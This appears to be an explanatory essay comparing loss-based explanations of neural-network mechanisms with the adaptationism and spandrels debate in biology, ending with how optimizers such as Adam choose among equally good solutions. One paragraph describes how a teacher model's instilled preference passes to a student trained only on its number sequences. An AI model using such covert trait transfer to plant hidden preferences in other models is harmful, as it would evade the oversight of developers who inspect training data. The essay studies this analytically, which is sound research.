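# Explaining neural network mechanisms by loss reduction, and the spandrels critique

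## What "it computes this because it lowers the loss" can mean

A neural network is a mathematical function that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as an image or text into an output. A training procedure adjusts the weights step by step. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the people who design this procedure mostly do not know what computations the network learns. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by breaking a network into parts, proposing a role for each part, and testing the proposal.

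When researchers find a part of a neural network with a recognisable job, they often say the network computes this because doing so lowers the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. Biologists also explain the traits of organisms by their benefits, and in 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin objected to treating every trait as an adaptation. Their objection applies to networks too, but how serious it is depends on what a researcher means by "because".

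### Networks and training

The loss measures how badly the network does on its training task. A language model, for example, predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. For every weight, one can calculate a slope: how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little and all the others stayed put. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope, and then repeats. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, writes the step as

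s → s − η∇L

where s is the full list of weights, ∇L is the gradient of the loss L, and η is a small number called the learning rate. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step uses the gradient from a random batch of the training data.

The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The simplest is plain SGD. Adam, a very common alternative, rescales each weight's step using a running record of that weight's past gradients. Many training runs also add regularization, which is any pressure on the weights beyond fitting the data. The usual kind is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step, so weights tend to shrink away unless the gradient counteracts the decay. The seed fixes the random starting weights and the order of the data. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, and a series of checkpoints gives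 a partial record of how the network developed.

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function to produce its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, each feeding the next. Most current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers (its embedding), run these lists through a stack of intermediate layers, and convert the result into probabilities for the next token (the unembedding). An intermediate layer contains neurons and attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. A head computes a "query" at the current position and a "key" at each position it can read, and it takes information mostly from positions whose keys match the query. Heads and neurons add their output to a running list of numbers at each position, called the residual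 stream, which every later layer can read.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations. A circuit is a group of components that together carry out a computation. One much-studied circuit contains an induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Ablation means removing or overwriting a component to see how the output changes.

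### Three claims in one sentence

The sentence "this head copies earlier tokens because that lowers the loss" can include claims about usefulness, origin, and optimality, each of which needs its own evidence.

The usefulness claim is that removing the head from the finished network would raise the loss. The natural test is to ablate the head and measure the loss on data like the training data. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that an ablation can show that a component matters without showing what it does. They also point to findings that later components partly compensate for an ablated attention head, by an amount that varies from input to input, so ablating a head that normally contributes a lot can have only a small effect. Some plausible claims of usefulness still fail under ablation. Language models trained to reason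 often interrupt themselves with "Wait" and try another approach, which many people assume helps. In the experiments in *Backtracking is Decorative*, removing the internal signal behind these interruptions cut backtracking by roughly half, but the models got the right answer as often as before.

The origin claim is that training built or kept the head because the head lowered the loss. Philosophers of biology have a worked-out version of this idea. On the "selected effects" theory that the philosopher Justin Garson defends, to say that the function of zebra stripes is to deter flies is to explain why zebras have stripes today. That explanation is correct only if stripes deterred flies in the past and striped zebras left more offspring as a result. Whether stripes deter flies now does not settle it. For a network, researchers can look for corresponding evidence by using checkpoints to see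 whether the loss fell as the head formed. Better evidence comes from retraining the network on data that removes the head's supposed benefit and seeing whether the head still forms. Studying the finished network alone cannot provide this evidence. In *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra criticizes pleasing stories for this reason.

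The optimality claim is that no available solution has a lower loss than the one the network learned. This means little until someone specifies what limits the available solutions, such as the architecture, the number of neurons, the data, and the penalty on large weights. With those fixed, a researcher can try to derive the best solution and compare it with what training produced. A single network that meets the same constraints with a lower loss refutes the claim. If the derived and trained solutions match, that supports the claim, but it does not explain why training reached this solution if others have the same loss.

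### How the claims come apart

An experiment in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) separates the three unusually well. Zhong and Andreas randomly initialized small transformers, froze the intermediate layers, and trained only the embedding and unembedding. With two intermediate layers and 1,024 numbers per position, these networks reached 100% accuracy on four tasks: addition modulo 199, addition of ten-digit numbers, looking up a value stored earlier in the sequence, and judging whether a string of parentheses balances.

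The embedding and unembedding each handle one position at a time, so the frozen layers must do any combining of information across positions. The usefulness claim is therefore true of those layers. The optimality claim also holds, at least if we measure by accuracy, because the model scores 100%. The origin claim is false, because training never changed those layers.

Training all the weights of an equally large transformer on the parentheses task gave a median accuracy of 92.3% over ten random starts. Full training could in principle have left the intermediate layers unchanged and found the perfect solution that embedding-only training found. So whatever it built in those layers was useful, and presumably came from steps that reduced the loss, but it was not the best solution available.

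Random layers have limits. When Zhong and Andreas tested narrower networks on memorising arbitrary pairings, the fully trained version got 80.5% right and the mostly frozen one 4.5%.

In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) froze only the weights that produce queries and keys, leaving them random. Induction heads still formed. The networks scored 97% on a lookup task where the standard transformer scored 100%, and came close to it in predicting ordinary text. Training did not change the query and key weights, but it shaped the activations that flow into them so that the random weights matched the right positions. When Dong and colleagues instead fixed the whole attention pattern at random, so that activations could not influence it, accuracy on the lookup task dropped to 11%. A claim that training produced a mechanism must therefore specify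 whether it refers to the weights or the circuit, since training can produce a circuit that runs through weights it never changed.

The remaining case is a component that formed because it lowered the loss but no longer lowers it. Suppose a network learning addition first builds a lookup table for common sums, which lowers the loss, and later learns a general method that gets every sum right. Deleting the table would then not raise the loss, so the usefulness claim is false of the table even though the origin claim is true.

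### Why gradient descent makes the origin claim tempting

Evolution has no gradient to follow. Training does, and this seems to make the origin claim much safer for networks than for animals. The reasoning can be put in one line. If weight i has slope gᵢ and moves by Δwᵢ, the change in the loss for a small step is approximately

ΔL ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ Δwᵢ

Plain gradient descent sets Δwᵢ = −η gᵢ, which makes the sum Σᵢ gᵢ Δwᵢ equal to −η Σᵢ gᵢ². Every term is zero or negative, so to first order, every weight that changes moves in the direction that lowers the loss on the current batch.

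Arthur goes further and counts gradient descent as a form of cumulative selection, a category that also includes natural selection. Cumulative selection requires that a system's state varies, that some states persist longer than others, and that each new state resembles the last. Under gradient descent, weights change quickly far from a good solution, where the loss is steep, and slowly near one, so good states persist longer. The gradient steers this variation, so it is not random, but Arthur argues that it can still count as selection because selective breeding also steers variation and nobody doubts that breeding is selection.

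That reply seems fair, but it shows only that gradient descent is the kind of process that can produce adaptations. Persistence in particular is weak evidence of benefit. Garson discusses a standard problem case in which hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, yet nobody thinks they are hard in order to resist erosion. Similarly, a neuron that is never active gets no gradient, so without weight decay its incoming weights stay unchanged even though they do nothing to lower the loss.

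The larger gap is between weights and structures. The algebra above covers single weights, but a head or a feature is a pattern across thousands of them. Each step changes all the weights at once, and the slope for any one weight is the sum of its effects on every example in the batch, through every path to the output. Suppose some weights move because this improves the handling of quotation marks, and the same movement makes a neuron respond to commas. The response to commas never lowered the loss, even though every training step followed the loss's slope.

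Even for single weights, the algebra overstates how reliably updates lower the loss, because it assumes tiny steps and measures the loss on the current batch. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, tested this with real steps and the loss on the whole training set. They multiplied each weight's movement by the slope of the loss for that weight, corrected for how slopes change during a step, and summed the results over the entire run. The totals for all the weights add up to the total change in loss. In an average step, only 50% to 58% of the weights that had any effect moved in a direction that lowered the loss, depending on the network and optimizer. In one image classifier trained with SGD, the movements of the first and last layers raised the loss over training as a whole, consistently across ten runs. Freezing the last layer at its random starting values gave a lower final training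 loss.

These were small image networks, and in several others every layer helped. The result is also about the path training took. Resetting the last layer would probably ruin the finished classifier, since the other layers have adapted to that layer. Every output passes through the last layer, so an ablation would show it to be indispensable, even though training's changes to it did net harm along the way.

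### The rival explanations

If a structure is present and the origin claim is false, something else has to account for it. The candidates are these:

- A byproduct, or spandrel, exists as a consequence of other structures and not because it lowered the loss itself.
- An optimizer artifact comes from the form of the update rule, and another optimizer would reach a similar loss without it.
- Chance of the seed means that the starting weights or the order of the data happened to favour this structure, and another run would lack it.
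- A leftover, or vestigial structure, lowered the loss earlier in training and remained after losing its use.
- Reuse, or exaptation, gives an existing structure a use other than the one that first produced it, so that its present benefit is real but does not explain its origin.

In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to classify handwritten digits and gave it extra outputs that were left out of the loss. These outputs still changed during training because they read from the same hidden layer as the digit outputs. Li and colleagues trained a second network, with the same random starting weights, only to reproduce the first network's extra outputs on pure noise. It classified 75% of real digits correctly without having seen one in training. The extra outputs evidently carried a good deal of information about digits as a byproduct of the shared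 layer, though carrying it had never lowered the first network's loss. The result depended on the two networks sharing starting weights, since a second network with different ones scored 9.5%, about what random guessing among ten digits would give.

A related effect in language models depends on the optimizer. A teacher model instructed to like cats writes sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers comes to like cats too. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that this happened reliably with Adam when only a small set of added weights was trained. Plain SGD brought the loss about as low without making the student fonder of cats, so a low loss did not require the preference.

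## The dispute over adaptation in biology

Gould, a palaeontologist, and Lewontin, a geneticist, accepted that natural selection builds adaptations, but objected that their colleagues called particular traits adaptations on too little evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* traces the underlying disagreement to the nineteenth century. By the 1930s the geneticist Ronald Fisher was arguing that selection is the only important influence on how traits evolve, while Sewall Wright thought other factors mattered too.

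### The spandrels paper

*The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) begins with St Mark's Cathedral in Venice, whose central dome rests on four round arches set in a square. Where two neighbouring arches meet, they leave a tapering triangular space that Gould and Lewontin call a spandrel. Any dome set on four arches in this way produces four such spaces, and the artists decorated what was there. Each spandrel holds a mosaic of an evangelist above a man pouring water, which fits the space so well that a visitor might think the architect planned the building around the pictures. Gould later explained, in *The Pattern of Life's History*, that he opened with architecture because it did not threaten anyone's conventional thinking, whereas an example from an organism would have annoyed strict Darwinians.

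The paper criticizes a procedure in which biologists divide an organism into traits and explain each trait as the best design for some job. If a trait falls short of the best design, they attribute the shortfall to a trade-off with another trait, so that selection explains the defect too. Gould and Lewontin doubt even the division into traits, because what looks like a trait may not be a unit. In their account, the human chin results from the interaction of two growth regions of the jaw, and a biologist who treats it as a separate trait will misunderstand its origin.

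Gould and Lewontin object that when one proposed use for a trait fails, biologists only look for another. If they cannot think of one, they assume that a use exists or that they know too little about how the animal lives. For example, biologists once thought the zigzag edges of some clam shells strengthened the shell, and later decided that they keep out large particles. Gould and Lewontin accept that the newer explanation may be right. They also discuss a museum label in Boston, which suggested that *Tyrannosaurus* used its tiny front legs to help itself up from lying down. Perhaps it did, but its ancestors had longer front legs, so biologists still need to explain why they shrank. They may have shrunk as a side effect of growth in the head and hind legs. Biologists could test this by comparing the proportions of related species.

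Gould and Lewontin's most detailed case is an experiment on mountain bluebirds. The biologist David Barash put a stuffed male near two nests while the resident male was away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked the model and their own mates the first time, and did so less and less on later visits. Barash reasoned that a male has more to lose from a rival before the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin point out that the males may simply have learned that the model was a dummy, and that Barash could have checked by showing it to a male for the first time after the eggs were laid. When other researchers repeated the study on eastern bluebirds, the males never attacked their mates. The researchers suggested that replacement mates might be scarce in their species and plentiful in Barash's, which made both results fit the theory.

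Gould and Lewontin list five alternatives to the claim that selection built a trait for its present use. One is chance, because the frequencies of gene variants drift at random in any finite population. A new variant with a selective advantage s has only about a 2s probability of becoming established, so a new variant with a 1% advantage disappears about 98 times in 100.

A trait can also evolve because it is correlated with something else that selection favoured. Some mites, flies and beetles reproduce while they are still larvae, which lets them breed quickly on short-lived fungi. Selection favoured the fast breeding, and the juvenile body they have when they breed is a by-product.

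Selection and good fit can also occur without each other. A mutation that doubles the number of eggs will spread, but if food limits how many young survive, the population ends up no better adapted than before. Corals and sponges often have shapes that suit the local current because the current moulds them as they grow, and genetically identical colonies can grow into different shapes.

Several solutions may also be equally good. The land snail *Cerion* nearly always has a white, thick, squat shell on windy coasts. The shell can become white by two developmental routes, thick by two and squat by three, and all twelve combinations occur in the Bahamas. Selection can explain why the shell is white, thick and squat, but which of the twelve combinations a given island has depends on history.

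The remaining alternative is the spandrel proper, a part that is present for other reasons and later becomes useful. Many clams have a pattern of chevrons on their shells, often hidden because the animal lives buried or an opaque layer covers the shell. In one species the chevrons form translucent windows, and symbiotic algae grow beneath them. The windows are useful to that species, but their usefulness cannot explain why the pattern appears on so many shells where it has no use.

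### Were the spandrels really spandrels?

Architects use "spandrel" for the flat triangle beside an arch in a rectangular frame. The curved triangle under a dome is a pendentive. Steadman, in *The spandrels of San Marco (or rather, the pendentives)*, recounts how the engineering historian Robert Mark objected in 1996 that pendentives carry the weight of the dome to its supports, with heavy masonry behind each one to stop the dome pushing the columns outwards. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued instead that the pendentives were a choice, because the builders could have held up the dome with brackets or with small arches across the corners. Mark thought Dennett was wrong, since those supports suit only much smaller domes.

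Gould (1997), in *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype*, replied that he and Lewontin had called two specific properties of these spaces byproducts, their number (four) and their roughly triangular shape. Both follow from setting a round dome on four arches, whatever load the masonry carries. He proposed using "spandrel" for any space left over by another design decision.

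This seems right, and it makes the idea more precise than it was in 1979. A piece of masonry can be designed as a support and also have a shape that nobody chose for its own sake. Anyone who calls something a byproduct therefore has to say which of its properties they mean and what those properties follow from.

Some biologists disliked the tone of the spandrels paper as much as its argument. Queller (1995) parodied its title in *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox* and criticised the paper as rhetoric. The spandrels paper's practical complaint still holds despite both objections, because the bluebird experiment lacked an obvious control, whatever one thinks of the architectural example.

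### How an optimality model works

An optimality model is a more demanding way to argue that a trait is an adaptation. The biologist specifies the options open to the animal, a currency that measures how good each option is, and the constraints that connect the two. The biologist then compares the model's best option with what the animal does.

The biologist Geoffrey Parker built a well-known model of this kind to work out how long male yellow dung flies should copulate. Females come to fresh cattle dung to lay their eggs, and males wait there to mate with them. Most of the females already carry sperm from earlier matings. After copulating, a male guards the female while she lays, then searches for another. Copulating for longer displaces more of the rival sperm but delays his next mating.

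Parker first had to find out how many more eggs a male fertilizes with each extra minute of copulation. As he recalls in *How Soon Hath Time… A History of Two "Seminal" Publications*, he had no genetic markers to tell one male's offspring from another's, so he irradiated some of the males. Their sperm still fertilized eggs, but those eggs did not hatch, so he could work out each male's share from the number that did. The last male to mate fertilized about 80% of the eggs on average, and his share rose with the length of copulation, though each extra minute added less.

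The options are the possible durations t. The currency is eggs fertilized per minute of reproductive activity. If g(t) is the number of eggs a male fertilizes by copulating for t minutes, and s is the time he spends searching and guarding for each female, his rate over a whole cycle is

R(t) = g(t) / (s + t)

The rate is highest where its slope is zero, which gives

g′(t) = g(t) / (s + t)

The left side is the number of eggs that one more minute would add, and the right side is the average number of eggs per minute over the cycle. Parker estimated this average at 0.23, so a male does best to leave once another minute would add less than about 0.23 eggs.

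*Evolutionary insight from a humble fly* (Simmons, Parker and Hosken, 2020) reports that the model's estimate of the best copulation time was 42 minutes, while males copulate for about 36. A version that also accounted for other males' behavior produced a similar estimate.

The predicted copulation time came from the fertilization experiments and from field timings of searching and guarding, and it could easily have been 10 minutes or 100. I would therefore count a prediction within six minutes of the observed time as real evidence that selection on fertilizations shaped the behaviour. The gap also matters less than it seems to, because R(t) is nearly flat around its peak and a male who stops a little early loses few eggs. But the model assumes that copulation time can evolve freely. The philosopher Elliott Sober notes that Parker offered no evidence of a gene for copulation time, and that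 many evolutionary biologists took the model seriously anyway.

### Repairing a missed prediction

Suppose the model's prediction had been off by thirty minutes. A biologist who is already sure that the trait is optimal would conclude that the model left something out, and would add a constraint or change the currency. With enough freedom to do this, the biologist could make any duration come out as optimal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the standard response among biologists who think selection explains nearly everything. They reject the model and build another, on the grounds that knowledge of nature is always imperfect. Their opponents think the mismatch might be evidence against selection.

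One prediction of the dung fly model fails in this way. A male who mates with a virgin has no rival sperm to displace, so his gains rise quickly, and one version of the model gives a best duration of only 11 minutes. But males copulate for as long with virgins as with other females. One can easily save the model by supposing that males cannot tell the difference. Since only about 3% of the females arriving at the dung are virgins, the best single duration is then close to 42 minutes again. This assumption may well be true, but if the failed prediction is the only evidence for it, it has not been tested.

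Another repair to the same model did much better. The early version assumed that incoming sperm directly pushes out the sperm in the female's storage organs, and it predicted far longer copulations for very small males than anyone observed. Tissue studies and isotope labelling then showed that sperm first enters a separate chamber, and that movements of the female's ducts carry it into storage. Simmons and colleagues report that a simulation of this indirect route, using measured values, came close to the observed durations for males of all natural sizes. The revised model also matched the increase in copulation time with female size. Independent evidence supported the new assumption, which also fit facts beyond the one that had prompted it. The bluebird researchers could have looked for similar support by counting the available females.

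The biologist John Maynard Smith, an early defender of optimality models, admitted in *Optimization Theory in Evolution* (1978) that the search for functions could degenerate into a test of ingenuity. He answered that testing a model tests its particular assumptions about what the animal can do, what selection favours and how the trait is inherited, not whether nature optimizes. If the model's prediction fails, at least one of those assumptions is wrong. Parker and Maynard Smith defended the same position in *Optimality Theory in Evolutionary Biology* (1990).

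That is a good defence of the models as tools for learning about animals. But if no failed model can count against the assumption of optimality, a run of successful models does little to establish it. Potochnik, in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, argues that most biologists do not need to establish it, because they seldom mean that selection was the only important influence on a trait. Often they mean only that the model correctly represents the part selection played.

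### Three kinds of adaptationism

People on both sides were often defending different claims. Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, separates them:

- Empirical adaptationism is a claim about nature: selection is so powerful, and so little constrained, that it is enough to predict and explain most of what evolution produces.
- Explanatory adaptationism is a claim about what matters: the apparent design of organisms is the big question in biology, and selection is the answer to it.
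- Methodological adaptationism is advice to researchers: the best way to study an organism is to look for adaptation and good design.

Each can be true without the others. Selection might explain only a minority of traits and still be the best explanation to look for first, because a precise prediction from selection makes it easier to notice when a trait has another cause.

The biologist Ernst Mayr held roughly this view. In *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?* (1983), he rejected the idea that every trait is optimal but argued that biologists should try explanations by selection first. Because it is very hard to prove that a trait is due to chance, he thought they should tentatively attribute it to chance only after those explanations had failed. *Splendor and misery of adaptation* argues for the reverse order, at least for genomes, where neutral evolution would be the starting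 hypothesis and adaptation would be accepted only if it explained the evidence better.

Dennett's main interest is the explanatory claim. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) he compares biology to reverse engineering, in which someone works out what a machine is for by asking why each part is as it is. He adds that good adaptationists are always looking for hidden constraints, and that their reasoning is the best way to find them. This is partly right, since it is hard to recognise the triangles at San Marco as leftovers without first understanding what holds up the dome. But the method only works if the investigator is willing to conclude that a part is a leftover, and Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists rarely did.

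### Testing whether selection is enough

Sober and the biologist Steven Orzack tried to make the empirical claim testable in *Optimality models and the test of adaptationism* (Orzack and Sober, 1994). They distinguish three statements about a trait. The weakest is that selection played some role in its evolution, which is true of most traits. A stronger one is that selection was an important cause. The strongest is that selection is a sufficient explanation and the trait is locally optimal, meaning better than any alternative that would not require a different kind of organism. Empirical adaptationism is the claim that the strongest statement is true of most traits.

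To test it, a biologist compares two models. The "censored" model includes selection but no other evolutionary influences. The uncensored model adds some of these, such as drift or the way genes determine the trait. Selection is sufficient if the censored model predicts the trait accurately and fits equally well across the individuals in a population, while the uncensored model fails to do one of these. The condition about individuals matters because an average can match the optimum even when most individuals are far from it.

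Robert Brandon and Mark Rausher objected to any use of optimality models to judge how important selection was, since that is a separate question from whether a trait is locally optimal. Godfrey-Smith pointed out that the two models usually differ in complexity, and that a more complex model tends to fit existing data better whether or not its extra factors are real.

Orzack and Sober also wanted to assemble results for many traits and see how often selection was sufficient, but an extensive literature search turned up only four analyses with the necessary measurements. Mingjun Zhang argues that testing the general claim in a biologically non-arbitrary way is virtually impossible, and that its supporters have not shown why the test would be worth doing. Comparing models for a single trait doesn't require a survey of many traits, and seems to be the more useful part of the proposal.

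### When the question assumes a function

The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd thinks the methodological advice is less harmless than it sounds. *Adaptationism and the Logic of Research Questions* (2015) argues that every possible answer to "What is the function of this trait?" names a function. If the trait is a byproduct, the researcher will think they haven't found the function yet, and keep looking. Lloyd prefers to ask which evolutionary factors account for the trait, because "it is a byproduct" is then an answer like any other.

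Lloyd's best-known example is the female orgasm, for which biologists have proposed many reproductive benefits. She argues that the evidence favours a byproduct account. On this account, selection maintains orgasm in men, and women have it because male and female embryos develop from the same early structures, which is also why men have nipples.

A gene's name can build in an assumption about its function. Compton, Ågren and colleagues (2024), in *The Elephant and the Spandrel*, discuss BRCA1 and BRCA2, which researchers named after breast cancer because mutations in them raise the risk of it. Versions of BRCA2 also occur in plants and fungi, which do not get breast cancer, and there it has a role in the cell divisions that precede sexual reproduction. Compton and colleagues make a similar argument about elephants, which get less cancer than their size would suggest. Many biologists infer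 that selection gave large animals special defences against tumours. Compton and colleagues propose that selection favoured better tissue maintenance in general, which a large animal needs just to develop properly, and that low cancer rates were a by-product. Their account suggests different medical research, because if it is right, a treatment that keeps tissues healthy in old age might also reduce cancer.

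### Exaptation and vestiges

Gould and Vrba (1982) introduced the term "exaptation" because biologists had no word for a useful trait that selection did not build for its present use. Such a trait may have arisen for another role or for none. They kept "adaptation" for traits that selection built for their current role. One example, which they take from Darwin, is the gaps between the skull bones of young mammals, which let the head compress during birth. Young birds and reptiles have the same gaps but hatch from eggs, so the gaps cannot have arisen to help with birth.

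A trait can go through several of these stages. In Gould and Vrba's scenario, feathers first kept animals warm, larger feathers on the arms then helped to catch insects, and both later proved useful for flight. Selection then reshaped the feathers for flight. The basic design of a modern feather is therefore an exaptation, though many of its details are adaptations.

Some biologists preferred to define adaptation by present usefulness, because they can measure it, while a trait's history is often lost. Gould and Vrba answered that claims about history can be tested too. For example, finding a small, feathered running dinosaur ancestral to birds would show that feathers did not originate for flight. Since the 1990s, palaeontologists have found many feathered dinosaurs that could not fly. These dinosaurs are relatives of birds and not necessarily ancestors, but they are very strong evidence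 that feathers had an earlier use.

The spotted hyena shows how a trait's present use can lead biologists to overlook other explanations for it. Females have a clitoris as large as the male's penis, and hyenas inspect each other's genitals when they meet after time apart. The zoologist Hans Kruuk could think of no other purpose for the female organ and inferred that it had evolved for this greeting. Gould and Vrba suggest that selection favoured large, dominant females, and that the high levels of male hormones that made them so also enlarged the clitoris. Measurements published in 1979 showed no difference in these hormones between male and female spotted hyenas. In two related species whose females are neither dominant nor masculinized, females had much lower levels than males. This fits Gould and Vrba's account, but they admit it would also fit the reverse, in which selection for the greeting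 raised the hormone levels and dominance was the side effect.

They also rule out explaining why something exists by its future benefit, because a future benefit cannot cause something to exist now. For example, genomes contain many repeated stretches of DNA, and spare copies of a gene can change and take on new roles. Some biologists concluded that the copies exist because evolution needs this flexibility. But the copies must have accumulated for some other reason, even if later evolution depended on them.

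Vestiges are adaptations that are no longer adaptive. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, give the human appendix as an example.

### A byproduct that follows from the mathematics

Most claims about biological byproducts depend on a reconstruction of the past. *Phenotypic spandrel* (François, Hemery and colleagues, 2015) derives such a byproduct instead. It examines how a T cell, a type of immune cell, distinguishes foreign molecules from the body's own. On a common view, the two differ in how long they stay bound to the cell's receptors. The cell has to respond to a few foreign molecules and ignore huge numbers of the body's own, so its response should depend on binding time and not on the number of molecules.

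In computer simulations that selected networks for this ability, the networks always developed a flaw as well. Molecules just below the threshold blocked the response to molecules that would have triggered one on their own. Biologists call this antagonism, and real immune cells show it too.

The derivation takes a few lines. Let T(L, μ) be the network's output when L molecules of quality μ are present, and suppose the cell responds when T reaches a threshold Θ. If only quality matters, then at the critical quality μc the output has to be the same for any number of molecules:

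T(L, μc) = Θ for every L

Now change the quality of one molecule by a small amount dμ. If the output varies smoothly, it changes by A dμ, where A is the same for each molecule because they are interchangeable. A must be positive, since molecules slightly better than μc have to push the output above the threshold. Finally, mix L₁ molecules of critical quality with L₂ slightly worse ones, of quality μc − dμ. To first order,

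T = T(L₁ + L₂, μc) − A L₂ dμ = Θ − A L₂ dμ

which is below Θ. The L₁ molecules would have triggered a response alone, and with the others present they do not.

In the simplest network that François and colleagues study, the output is the average quality of all the molecules present. If the threshold is 4, a thousand molecules of quality 4.5 give an output of 4.5, and the cell responds. Adding a thousand molecules of quality 3 lowers the average to 3.75, and the cell stops responding.

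Like the triangles at San Marco, antagonism is unavoidable only under certain conditions. A cell that could detect the single longest binding time would avoid it, because a maximum does not vary smoothly in the way the proof requires. A network would also avoid it if a molecule had to stay bound through a very long series of chemical steps. One published model with 25 steps shows no antagonism, though real cells may not have that many available.

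The proof also doesn't establish how strong the antagonism is for different molecules. In the averaging network, it gets stronger as quality falls. That would be disastrous for an immune system, because the body's own molecules are the lowest in quality and by far the most common. In real T cells, antagonism is strongest for molecules just below the threshold and disappears for the body's own. François and colleagues reproduce that pattern with networks that combine several binding steps with internal feedback. Selection may therefore have shaped how antagonism varies with quality in T cells, even if it never favoured antagonism itself.

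They caution that it is hard to be certain a trait in living cells is a spandrel without detailed historical evidence. The simulations avoid this difficulty because the researchers chose what to select for and did not include antagonism.

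## Equally good solutions and how the optimizer picks one

Many different settings of a neural network's weights usually fit the training data equally well. This poses the same problem as the *Cerion* snails, which reach one useful shell by several routes.

To explain why training reached solution A, we also have to explain why it did not reach solution B. If both have the same loss, loss reduction cannot explain the difference, because it applies equally to both. Something else made the difference, such as the starting weights, the order of the data or the optimizer. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others with the same loss.

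The loss still explains a lot. It rules out nearly all settings of the weights, and every optimizer discussed here follows its gradient. But two optimizers can follow the gradient of the same loss and reach different solutions.

### Two weights and one equation

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and predicts a·x₁ + b·x₂ for an input (x₁, x₂). There is one training example, the input (2, 1) with the answer 5, and the loss is the squared error:

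L = (2a + b − 5)²

The loss is zero everywhere on the line 2a + b = 5, which includes (0, 5), (2, 1) and (2.5, 0).

The slope of the loss is 4(2a + b − 5) for a and 2(2a + b − 5) for b. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its slope, so a always moves twice as far as b. Starting from zero and taking small steps, it follows the points (2t, t) and meets the line at (2, 1). Sign descent uses only the sign of each slope and moves every weight by the same amount, so it follows (t, t) and meets the line at (5/3, 5/3).

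Both solutions have zero loss, but they give different predictions for new inputs. For the input (0, 1), the prediction is b, which is 1 after gradient descent and about 1.67 after sign descent. To explain why the first model has b = 1, we have to mention where training started and how gradient descent sizes its steps.

Sign descent is closely related to Adam, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients (the square root of their average square). On Adam's first step, every weight therefore moves about the same distance, regardless of the size of its gradient.

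The solution that sign descent reaches also depends on the choice of axes. Suppose we describe the same problem with a weight p that measures distance along the direction (2, 1) and a weight q that measures distance at right angles to it. The loss does not depend on q, so sign descent changes only p and ends at (2, 1) in the original coordinates, which is where gradient descent ends with either set of axes.

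### Recovering a hidden matrix

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, studies this dependence on axes in models whose weight matrix W is the product of two others, W = UVᵀ. Let Q be a rotation, so that QQᵀ is the identity matrix. Rotating both factors leaves the product alone:

(UQ)(VQ)ᵀ = UQQᵀVᵀ = UVᵀ

Any loss that depends only on W has the same value for the rotated factors as for the originals. If G is the gradient for U, the gradient after the rotation is GQ, and a step of gradient descent gives UQ − ηGQ = (U − ηG)Q, which is the result of the original step, rotated. Two runs that start from rotated copies therefore have the same W at every step. This isn't true of Adam, because it squares each entry of the gradient, and squaring the entries before a rotation gives a different result from squaring them after. It is true of a variant that Singh calls scalar-Adam,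 which uses one shared average for all the weights.

To see how much this matters, Singh tested how well the optimizers could recover a 40 × 40 matrix from 462 measurements, each a random weighted sum of its entries. The matrix had rank 3, meaning it was a sum of three simple patterns, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row. Because the matrix has 1,600 entries, infinitely many matrices fit the measurements exactly. But a rank-3 matrix of this size has only 231 degrees of freedom, so a method biased toward low rank has a good chance of finding the right one.

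Singh started U and V near zero, used no regularization, and trained until the loss was below 10⁻⁷. The recovery error is the solution's distance from the hidden matrix, relative to that matrix's size. The effective rank is roughly the number of patterns that contribute noticeably to the solution. Each result is an average over three seeds, using the learning rate at which that optimizer recovered the matrix best. The less familiar optimizers are published methods that rescale gradients in other ways.

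| Optimizer | Unaffected by rotation | Recovery error | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | yes | 0.00 | 3.0 |
| Gradient descent | yes | 0.13 | 4.5 |
| Scalar-Adam | yes | 0.20 | 5.4 |
| Shampoo | yes | 0.29 | 7.0 |
| Lion | no | 0.42 | 10.6 |
| Signum | no | 0.45 | 7.8 |
| RMSProp | no | 0.53 | 12.8 |
| Adafactor | no | 0.54 | 10.7 |
| Adam | no | 0.57 | 14.4 |

Adam had the lowest training loss of the nine and the worst recovery. Its error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 over a hundredfold range of learning rates.

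Gradient descent prefers low rank because of how patterns grow from a small start. In a simplified version where the patterns do not interact, a pattern whose true strength is s has a current strength w that grows as

dw/dt = 2ηw(s − w)

While w is tiny, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to s. By the time w has grown a millionfold for a pattern with s = 1, it has grown only a thousandfold for one with s = 0.5. Gradient descent therefore fits the strongest patterns first, and it may fit all the data before w has grown much for the weak ones. Adam takes relatively large steps on weights with small gradients, so the weights for many patterns grow together.

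Nine optimizers differ in many ways, so Singh also built a series of update rules between Adam and scalar-Adam. Each rule divides the step by (the weight's own scale)ᵖ × (the shared scale)¹⁻ᵖ, so p = 1 gives Adam and p = 0 gives scalar-Adam. With everything else fixed, including the learning rate at 0.001, the error fell steadily from 0.576 to 0.201 as p went from 1 to 0.

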